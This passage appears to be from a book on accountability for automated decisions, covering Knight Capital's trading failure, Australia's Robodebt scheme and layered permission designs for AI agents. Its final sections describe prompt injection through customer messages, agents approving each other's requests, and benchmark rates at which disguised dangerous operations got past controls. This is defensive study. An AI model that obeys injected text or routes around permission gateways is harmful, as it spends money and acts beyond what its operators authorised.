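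In an earlier incident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk used test data left over from a weekend exercise to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not check, as it should have, whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 did not help either. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The wording was a drafting error that he did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that Knight was following the rule. His signature showed who was responsible, but it did not validate the controls, because he was relying on the same staff whose assessment had missed the gap.

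In the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so the failure had already cost Knight's shareholders far more.

The SEC's order was against the company alone. The technician who missed the server was closest to the error and could easily have become a moral crumple zone, but the SEC focused on the lack of a second check. That was fairer than blaming one employee for a slip that Knight should have expected. But because the order covered only the company, the chief executive, who must certify the controls under the rule, faced no personal penalty in this case.

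### Cost, delay and loose limits

When the SEC proposed the rule, critics objected to the cost. The SEC estimated that an average broker would spend $51,000 to build or upgrade its controls and about $47,000 a year to maintain them. One critic expected maintenance by an outside supplier to cost over $1 million a year, and another said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its averages were low because most brokers already had many of the checks. Knight lost about 230 times that $2 million in one morning, but its loss does not prove that the controls are worth the expense for a small broker with few orders. The rule partly allows for this by letting brokers fit their controls to their business.

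Another objection was delay, since some traders compete over millionths of a second. The SEC accepted that the checks would slow orders, might restrict some small trading firms and could reduce trading. Its best reply was that the rule binds all brokers, so a careful broker would not risk losing customers to one that offered faster access with no checks.

Critics also doubted that a chief executive should certify technical controls, and some suggested the chief risk officer instead. The SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible and estimated that certifying would take five hours a year. Knight's defective certificate gives the critics some support. A chief executive can read a report in five hours but cannot find out in that time what is missing from it.

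The rule's most serious weakness is that it lets brokers choose their own limits. SEC staff say that choosing a limit takes "reasonable business judgment", although the broker must be able to show why it chose that figure and how it meaningfully limits the risk. A $10 billion limit for a small customer would be checked before every trade but would block almost none.

Some limits appear to be too loose. The *Market Access Rule*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists among its findings unreasonable capital limits for trading desks and credit limits for customers. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, some brokers had also let a trading venue set their limits for bond orders, which falls short of "direct and exclusive control", and a few were not sure what those limits were. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for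 2026* again mentions unreasonable limits and missing explanations for them, so the problem has lasted. FINRA does not report how many brokers had these faults, so the findings do not show how common they are.

Serious errors have continued. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million in 2015 to settle SEC charges under the market access rule, after a software error sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, where different rules apply, meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The trader had been able to dismiss the on-screen warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

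Citigroup's case shows the difference between a hard block, which rejects an order, and a soft block, which lets a person release it. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes how some brokers make soft blocks more reliable by requiring staff to write down why they released an order and having a supervisor review the reasons separately. The report also describes brokers that monitor the combined effect of child orders over a short period, test whether their hard blocks work, and make sure temporary limit increases expire. FINRA offers these practices as examples and does not require them.

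### The same split for AI agents

FINRA also warns in its report that AI agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". In January 2026 it invited brokers to describe how they were dealing with agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The market access rule covers both automated and manual orders, so it already applies to an agent that sends share orders to a US exchange through a broker, but not to one that pays suppliers or issues loans.

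*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, published in August 2026, proposes a similar split for those tasks as well as for investment. The AI model cannot move money and can only submit a "financial action intent", a form with fixed fields such as the amount, the recipient, the agent's identity and the named person who answers for its mandate. A separate program then applies fixed rules to check the mandate, the limits and any approvals, and either refuses with a reason code or issues a permission.

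The permission covers only the exact action on the form, expires after a short time and works once. The payment software checks it again before paying, so a permission to pay one supplier can't be used to pay another. If the control program is unavailable, the agent cannot pay, and staff must follow a manual procedure agreed in advance. Developers have proposed related permission systems for AI agents outside finance.

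A single-use permission would address the type of error that occurred at Knight, provided that the router needed a new one for every child order and that this requirement applied on every route to the market. Nobody knew that Knight's eighth server was an open route, and a control installed only on the other seven would not have stopped its orders.

Researchers at University College London tested a prototype of a separate payment control on 48 invented cases and compared it with two simpler designs. One gave the agent direct access to payments, and the other checked requests inside the software running the agent. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests. Another 36 cases were attacks, such as a changed recipient, an expired mandate or a reused permission. The agent with direct access carried out all 36, the check inside the agent's software let 20 through, and the separate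 control let none through. In the last four cases, the payment went out but the service never arrived. The separate control kept these open as unresolved, while the other two designs marked them complete.

These results show that the prototype does what its designers intended, but not how well it would work in a bank, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the competing designs, and no live AI model took part. The paper makes no claim about performance in real use. The tests also did not include a series of valid requests that together exceed a total limit, or several requests arriving at once. A bank would need to test both before relying on the prototype, since a running total can fail in those conditions.

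## An unlawful rule run by machine: Australia's Robodebt

Unlike Knight's router, which sent orders that nobody at the company wanted, the software behind Robodebt did what the Australian government had asked for. It compared people's welfare records with their tax records and sent demands for money to those whose figures did not match. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

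In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. Her overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

### How averaging created debts

Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the benefit for each fortnight depended on what the person actually earned in it, so that people received help when they needed it. The tax office recorded the total that each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. To compare the two records, the software divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*.

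Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer's tax return covers the whole year, so the software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She should have received only A$50 a fortnight based on her averaged earnings, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department adds a 10% penalty and asks her for A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

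If the employer had reported her exact dates of work, the software would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers could give the whole tax year as the period of work, and exact dates do not help someone whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the department's data for the Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

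The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Even without these faults, it would still have charged the woman A$6,435, because the tax record was accurate and the software divided it correctly. News reports often blame the technology, however. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, for example, refers to a "faulty automated algorithm".

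The fault was in the policy link, where the government had adopted an unlawful rule that an average was enough to prove a debt. A cap on each debt, like the delegated limits that developers propose for AI agents, would only have made the unlawful debts smaller.

### What the officers used to do

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had for years compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if neither could explain the difference, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. This was validation, because the officer tested the mismatch against evidence from another source.

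Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, far too many for staff to review individually. The department planned to handle most of them with little or no human involvement. It sent each recipient a letter directing them to a website that showed their employer's figure for their income. If the recipient did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software averaged the income and the department claimed the debt. The yearly total was often right, so people could confirm it without realising that the department would average it to calculate a debt, because nobody warned them.

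Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ, in *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, that the system had in effect moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to recipients. They were badly placed to meet it because DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the claims went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Australia had no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets a person object to a decision because a machine alone made it.

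DHS had good reason to expect many people not to respond, because only about 40% had made contact during its 2015 trials. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials. By 27 January 2017, it had claimed averaged debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

Governments are entitled to recover real overpayments, and recipients do make mistakes, partly because their pay periods seldom match Centrelink's fortnights. DHS could have used computers to find income discrepancies and left officers to prove the debts, but that would have lost most of the expected savings. The automated scheme still saved less than forecast because DHS had overestimated the number and size of the debts and had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

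The Commission heard from people who had to choose between buying food and repaying Centrelink. Jenny Miller told it about her son Rhys, who worked in Melbourne on an uneven income. He took his own life on 26 January 2017, after the scheme raised debts against him. According to TRT World, the inquiry found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides. Holmes concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

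### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services (DSS), the department responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should continue to consider changes to the law.

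By 26 February, DHS had drafted a budget proposal stating that the plan needed no legislation. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. In *Justice for Robodebt*, Greggery (2023), the Commission's senior barrister, writes that no official clearly explained the reversal to the Commission. He notes that the government needed the votes of minor parties and independents to pass laws in the Senate, where many of its bills were already waiting. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed, because it still promised 866,857 reviews and almost the same savings.

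In late 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers ran many stories of false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, explained the averaging error in a letter to the human services minister, Alan Tudge. In January 2017 a DHS employee, Colleen Taylor, told the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, that Campbell's message to staff denying any change was misleading. A DHS lawyer also advised that the law did not permit averaging. While Campbell was on leave, her stand-in had ordered advice from government lawyers outside the department. The Commission concluded that Campbell stopped this work when she returned.

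Tudge defended the scheme. North Coast Voices, a blog, quotes the Commission's finding that he abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in the same month. DSS gave him new legal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The lawyer who wrote it had approved the opposite advice in 2014, and the Commission concluded that a senior colleague had pressured her. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS handed it over but said that DHS had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the tax data. This was untrue, because recipients had always been able to correct it.

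The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. DHS staff had contributed a good deal to his report, but ministers then cited it as independent proof that the scheme was lawful. It was weak validation because, as in the legal review before the Minab strike, the reviewer relied on information from the people whose work he was checking.

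Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn departmental decisions, cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but neither appealed nor stopped averaging. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal and forced the department to defend its method. The lower level did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

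In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent DSS draft advice that the department could not use averaging to work out a recipient's entitlement. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Greggery describes a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft. The Commission recommended that the departments either finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

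Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a university student, sued in early 2019. DHS recalculated her debt and then reduced it to zero, but her lawyers argued that the court should still rule on the method. Within weeks Deanna Amato brought a similar case, which DHS could not end in the same way. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government conceded Amato's case and ended the practice in November 2019, almost five years after the first warning.

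### Who paid and who lost their jobs

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off other debts. It settled a class action in November 2020. Under that settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, it paid about A$112 million in compensation.

The claimants reopened the case on the Commission's evidence and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Beach approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026 and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The money comes from public funds, and no court decided whether particular officials had committed misfeasance, because the parties settled.

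About 125,000 people are due to share the new compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The average share would be roughly A$3,500 after the A$35 million commission that Beach allowed the company funding the lawsuit. The company has appealed over its payout, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

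The public service also disciplined its own staff. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of those breaches, according to Media Dragon (2026), a blog, and had left the service before the findings. Penalties such as demotion have no effect on someone who has already resigned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law so that the service could make a formal disciplinary declaration against former staff and department heads.

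### The sealed referrals

Holmes put her most serious allegations in a sealed chapter and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC decided in April 2024 not to investigate and announced the decision in June. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated inquiries would be oppressive (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*).

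More than 1,200 people complained. The NACC's independent inspector, Gail Furness, found in October 2024 that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had committed "officer misconduct" by mishandling a conflict of interest. He had a close association with one of the six. Sorensen writes in *Mistake or misconduct?* that Brereton had promised to stay out of decisions about that person, but chaired the hour-long meeting on the referrals and left the room for eight minutes. Media Dragon identifies the person as Campbell, who had served with Brereton in the army reserve.

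Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and ruled in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate all six. A deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the refusal oversaw the work, and Brereton stayed out of it. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published on 11 March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.
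- Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The NACC found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They were Morrison, Campbell, the DHS chief lawyer Annette Musolino and the DSS official Catherine Halbert. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court, and the other evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

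The new inquiry partly supports the NACC's original reason for refusing. Most of the documents that the two departments produced were already available. But 35 days of private hearings yielded admissions that the Royal Commission did not have.

### What those criticised say

While the scheme was running, officials' strongest argument was that they averaged income only when a recipient had failed to provide anything better, and that the tax data was then the best available evidence. DHS had averaged incomes before Robodebt, though only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. But a yearly total does not show how much a person earned in a particular fortnight, whether or not that person replied.

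Morrison also relies on the earlier practice, though the Royal Commission had called his evidence about it untrue. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he replied that the NACC's report supported his evidence and cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

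That is a good answer to an accusation of corruption, but it does not address his role responsibility as minister. He had signed a briefing that said the plan needed new legislation, so when he took a proposal to Cabinet a few weeks later that said it did not, he could have asked what had changed.

Campbell told the NACC that she did not recall her deputy, Malisa Golightly, telling her that DSS no longer thought the plan needed legislation. Golightly, who had worked closely on the proposal, died before the Royal Commission began, so neither the Commission nor the NACC could question her.

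### Many hands and an accountability sink

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their contribution and by whether they had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively.

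Many people were involved in Robodebt. One department designed it, another was responsible for the law, two ministers received the first briefing, and several lawyers wrote advice that others could ignore. Yet the Royal Commission, which obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, could often establish who had known what. The NACC could also show that Withnell and Wilson each meant to mislead. On Thompson's approach, both are open to blame however many colleagues took part.

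Responsibility was hard to prove, often for practical reasons and not only because it was shared. Memories had faded after seven years, although Greggery doubted some of the claimed lapses, and little remained of the notes from the first meeting between Campbell and Morrison. Australian law also barred the Commission from using what officials had told the Senate in 2017 to test their honesty. Missing evidence can look like a responsibility gap to an outsider, even if somebody did have the knowledge and control needed to be held responsible.

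Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes a different mechanism, the *accountability sink*, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A rule or system makes the decision, so the person it harms cannot reach anyone with the power to change it. For example, an airline employee may have to tell a passenger that she has lost her seat but cannot give it back, and the manager who set the policy never hears her complaint.

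The description closely fits a recipient's experience of Robodebt. The letter had no phone number for the compliance division, and the division's officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The debt notice did not explain the calculation. Some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector. If a recipient won at the tribunal, the decision changed only her own case.

It fits the senior officials much less well. Davies's manager doesn't know about the passenger, but Campbell received Taylor's email and Tudge received the letter about averaging. The departments' lawyers had written down the legal problem before the first debt. The system kept individual complaints away from the people in charge, but they had heard the criticism in other ways and continued the scheme.

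The NACC's two findings concern misleading other officials. No individual has had to answer in court for the debts or for the decision to keep claiming them after the warnings.

### After the Commission

In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations. According to the NACC, the government has since tightened the budget process and the rules for responding to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had wanted every Cabinet proposal to include the legal advice on whether it needed new legislation, so ministers would have seen the 2014 warning.

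It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a clear route to review. It asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems as well. In October 2026 the present Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, criticised a program that determines how much support older Australians receive at home. Assessors enter the data but cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Anderson found that the agency in charge had not carried out the Commission's recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian.

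## Separating proposal, permission and execution in AI agents

In Robodebt, two government departments, their lawyers, a tribunal and a computer program each handled part of the chain, and years later the Royal Commission could still establish who had known what. An AI agent can carry out nearly the whole chain within one program. The online shop's refund agent reads the complaint, concludes that the customer should get her £180 back and sends it, perhaps within seconds. An investigator may afterwards find no point where one link ended and the next began.

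This happens partly because a language model receives everything as one run of text, called its context: the shop's instructions, the refund rules, the customer's message, the results of earlier steps and the agent's own plan. Developers may label the parts, but current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agent can therefore treat a sentence in a customer's message as an order, which security researchers call *prompt injection*.

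The other cause is that the agent usually holds the credentials itself. Suresh and Gao (2026) observe in *AgentCap* that these often stay valid for a whole session. Someone who steers the model then doesn't have to get past an access check, because the agent is already logged in.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to get approval before it does anything dangerous. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each judge 150 proposed operations five times. Their decisions let plainly dangerous operations go ahead 78.1% of the time. That figure overstates how often the models themselves approved these operations, because Jing counted "ask for confirmation" as a yes, assuming that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. Depending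 on the model, all five answers agreed on only 48.7% to 71.3% of the cases.

Designers have therefore moved the control out of the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) compares putting a permission code in the prompt, where the model may ignore it, with checking for the code in the software that runs the agent's tools, which refuses any high-risk call without it.

### Five steps for one refund

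*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides an agent's act into three phases: propose, decide and execute. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) splits the work further. One layer proposes an act, a second decides on it, a third issues the authorisation, an enforcement point verifies the authorisation, and the target system carries out the act. The coffee grinder refund can follow these five steps.

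The model starts by filling in a form with fixed fields: the action "refund", the order number, £180, the card used for payment, and the reason "damaged in transit". The form accepts only actions from a finite list, so the model cannot invent a new kind of payment. It also cannot contact the bank. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model never holds credentials for refunds or payments and can only submit proposals.

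A policy component then decides. This is ordinary software that applies written rules, so the same form gets the same answer under the same conditions. In Suresh and Gao's version, seven conditions must all hold:

- the agent is not in quarantine;
- the action is in the catalogue;
- sensitive details, such as the payee, come from a source the operator trusts;
- the policy allows this action for the stated purpose;
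- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent already has permission for every step this one depends on, such as reading the order;
- the new permission would not combine dangerously with one the agent already holds.

The model states its own purpose, so the statement doesn't prove its real aim. It only prevents a permission for one purpose from being used for another. The shop adds its own rules to these general conditions. The grinder arrived nine days ago, £180 is below the £200 limit, and Helen Marsh's delegation is in force, so permission is granted.

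The component now issues a *token*, a short signed record that permits this agent to make this refund in this session. In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once, much like the permissions in the financial design based on trading controls. *Insuring Every Action* adds a digital fingerprint, or *hash*, of the facts behind the decision. If a colleague refunds the customer by hand in the meantime, the order record changes and its hash no longer matches, so the token fails.

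The agent presents the token to an enforcement point, a gateway that contains no AI and sits in front of the payment system. The gateway verifies the signature, expiry time and remaining uses, and checks that the agent, action and target match those in the token. Every check that Suresh and Gao timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious problem for this part of the design.

Last, the payment system sends £180 and returns a receipt, which joins the proposal, the decision and the token in the record.

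The gateway helps only if every route to the money passes through it. According to *guardscope* (2026), most access-control systems for agents make decisions inside the agent's own process, and checks on tool calls can miss actions that reach the operating system indirectly. Knight Capital's forgotten eighth server was a similar unguarded route.

### When the answer is no

Suppose the customer asks the shop to pay the refund into a bank account and gives its number in her message. The agent accepts the request and enters the account on the form. The policy component blocks the payment because the shop has marked the payee as a sensitive detail and this number appears only in the message. This rule applies whether or not she is honest. If the number also appeared in a source the shop trusts, such as her verified customer profile, the payment would go through.

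Designers disagree about who should hear of a refusal. *Sapien* (2026) returns it to the agent, which can correct itself, because sending every refusal to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto people. The refund agent could then propose the original card. But the customer may have closed that card, in which case no automatic answer would help her. For such cases, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lets the gateway send a lawful but consequential action to a person, instead of approving or refusing it, and record that person's decision with the agent's proposal.

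Refusals can also count against the agent. Suresh and Gao start each agent with a trust score *t* of 0.8. Every anomaly, including a refusal, multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. After the second, the agent loses the right to change anything, and after the third it is quarantined. Each normal result raises the score by only 0.01 × (1 − *t*).

These settings could be harsh in practice. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to make a payment. After one refusal, even a mistaken one, an agent at 0.56 would need 79 normal results before it could make another payment. A shop that adopted both rules would soon have customers waiting for refunds, and someone would be tempted to turn the score off.

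### Agents that approve each other

A larger shop might use one agent for claims and another for payments. In *AgentCap*, an agent that hands a permission to another cannot change the permitted action or target, increase the number of uses or extend the expiry time, and each handover reduces the number of further handovers allowed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an agent's authority as the overlap of what everyone along the chain holds. If Marsh may refund up to £500, lets the claims agent refund up to £200, and the claims agent passes on a limit of £100, the payments agent cannot refund £180, whatever the claims agent tells it.

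Delegation of this kind keeps authority traceable to Marsh, but mutual approval between agents does not. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, whereas agents can do so by passing the request to one another. If the claims agent asks a checking agent for approval, and the checker is the same model reading the same summary, the shop gets two logged approvals based on only one judgment.

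Using a different model as the checker helps, though less than one might hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. *Pramana* (2026) adds that nobody can measure a checking model's accuracy without knowing the right answers, and a stronger model used to supply them would need checking too.

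*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that every model tested as a checker tended to overstate what it could verify, so the operator has to set a checker's scope in advance. A reviewer can also do harm by overturning a correct decision. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that the balance between corrections and new errors varied widely across two models and two invented settings, so anyone who adds a reviewer needs to consider whether it should be allowed to overrule the agent.

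Even a good checking agent cannot be held responsible for its approval. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that an agent's "approval" makes no one responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. The policy component is also software, but it avoids this problem because it applies rules that Marsh approved under her own name and that a persuasive message cannot change. A checking agent can still help by spotting claims that a person should see.

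### What the tests found

Most of these designs are proposals. Goujon marks the status of every figure in his book and labels none as measured. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* includes measurements of its decision software, but the full system has not yet been tested with a working agent.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, grade such evidence on a scale from E0, an untested concept, through offline benchmarks, replays of past incidents, and deployments, to E4, a controlled comparison of outcomes in real operation. They examined 22 AI systems for keeping online services running. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits, though neither had E4 evidence. The survey covers published research, so companies may well run systems with more freedom to act.

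The two most complete tests of separated designs both reach the second grade, offline benchmarks. Jing's design has a planner that drafts actions, a gate that decides whether to allow them, an executor that holds the privileges and an auditor that reviews the log. Jing took the idea from imperial China, where one department drafted decisions, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. The agent can run commands and change files on a computer.

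Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter or reuse an approval, and 32 breakdowns such as a missing policy file. The table covers the normal tasks and the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Controls in place | Disguised operations that got through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate with fixed rules | 43.6% | 0% |
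| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A *sandbox* is an operating system feature that confines a program to certain files and functions, whatever the program requests. The sandbox produced all of the last improvement, so the separation of roles produced only the earlier ones. Another control ties each approval to the exact contents of the approved file. It raised the block rate for attempts to alter or reuse an approval from 61.3% to 90.3%.

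The 11.1% is six refusals among the 54 normal tasks. Jing attributes them to the gate allowing work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. An administrator could correct that by making the gate's and sandbox's lists match. With none of these controls and only an instruction to seek approval, Claude Opus 5 failed on one of 30 normal tasks and let through 53 of 59 disguised operations. The two samples differ, but the difference in security is too large for that to explain.

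The headline figure of 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a clear result succeeded (7.6%). The match is partly luck, because the simulation had not predicted success in any of those five cases. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area without any warning. Jing wrote both the cases and the rules, and used a single Windows computer. The experiment did not test agents that collude, so it provides no evidence about mutual approval.

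The tests also helped Jing by exposing four software faults that a design review had not found. One let an agent use the same approval repeatedly.

Suresh and Gao used two public benchmarks in which attackers use outside text to try to redirect an agent during tasks such as banking and travel booking. On the 949 attacked tasks of the first, the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 33.2% with GPT-5.4, both older OpenAI models. The separate permission system cut these rates to 5.1% and zero. On the second benchmark, it cut the rate from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4.

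With no attack under way, the completion rate for ordinary tasks dropped by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. This matters because an agent that fails at one more task in ten may not be worth running. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, and they wrote the policies themselves from descriptions of the tasks. A company that cannot list its agent's tasks in advance would probably see a larger drop. A rival system, in which a model writes the rules for each task as it arises, completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks on the first benchmark, compared with 78.4% for Suresh and Gao's.

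Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive detail that nobody had marked as sensitive. The enforcement point applied the policy correctly, but the configuration file lacked the line that would have protected the detail. Whoever wrote the file had role responsibility for that line.

### A record that can support a verdict

A separated design produces a record at every step, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines what those records must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict. It writes the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the policy result, *r* the responsible component or chain, and *σ* a guarantee that the record is intact. The table applies this to a refund that the agent first proposed sending to the customer's bank account and then to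 her card.

| Part of the verdict | What the shop's record holds | What an auditor cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | £180 to the card that paid, at 14.02 | Whether the right person got the right sum |
| Context | One refusal, then a changed proposal | Whether the agent was trying to get round the refusal |
| Policy result | Complies with the 30-day and £200 rules | Whether the payment broke a rule |
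| Responsible chain | Marsh, claims agent, payment gateway | Who authorised the agent that paid |
| Integrity | A signature on every entry | Whether someone rewrote the entry later |

For the policy result, Nian and colleagues allow three answers: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the question is undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Suppose the shop's log holds the amount, payee and time of 10,000 refunds but no delivery dates. An auditor can check every refund against the £200 limit but can't check any of them against the 30-day rule. Because the engineer left out that column, the rule was already impossible to audit when the first refund went out.

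Log integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts only additions. At level 2, each entry carries a hash of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the company's own system.

Strong records can add little delay. One system that intercepts an agent's actions and writes level 3 records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action. It was more reliable at recording which program acted than at recording the full chain back to a person, which is the part a court or regulator would care about most. Jing found that when two programs wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight the loss rose to 31.32%. A lock that made the programs take turns eliminated the loss, but each entry then took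 about four and a half times as long to write.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes what hashes and signatures can show. A hash can show that nobody has altered an entry since its creation, but not that the entry was true. A signature identifies the key that signed and does not prove that the key's holder had the authority to approve anything.

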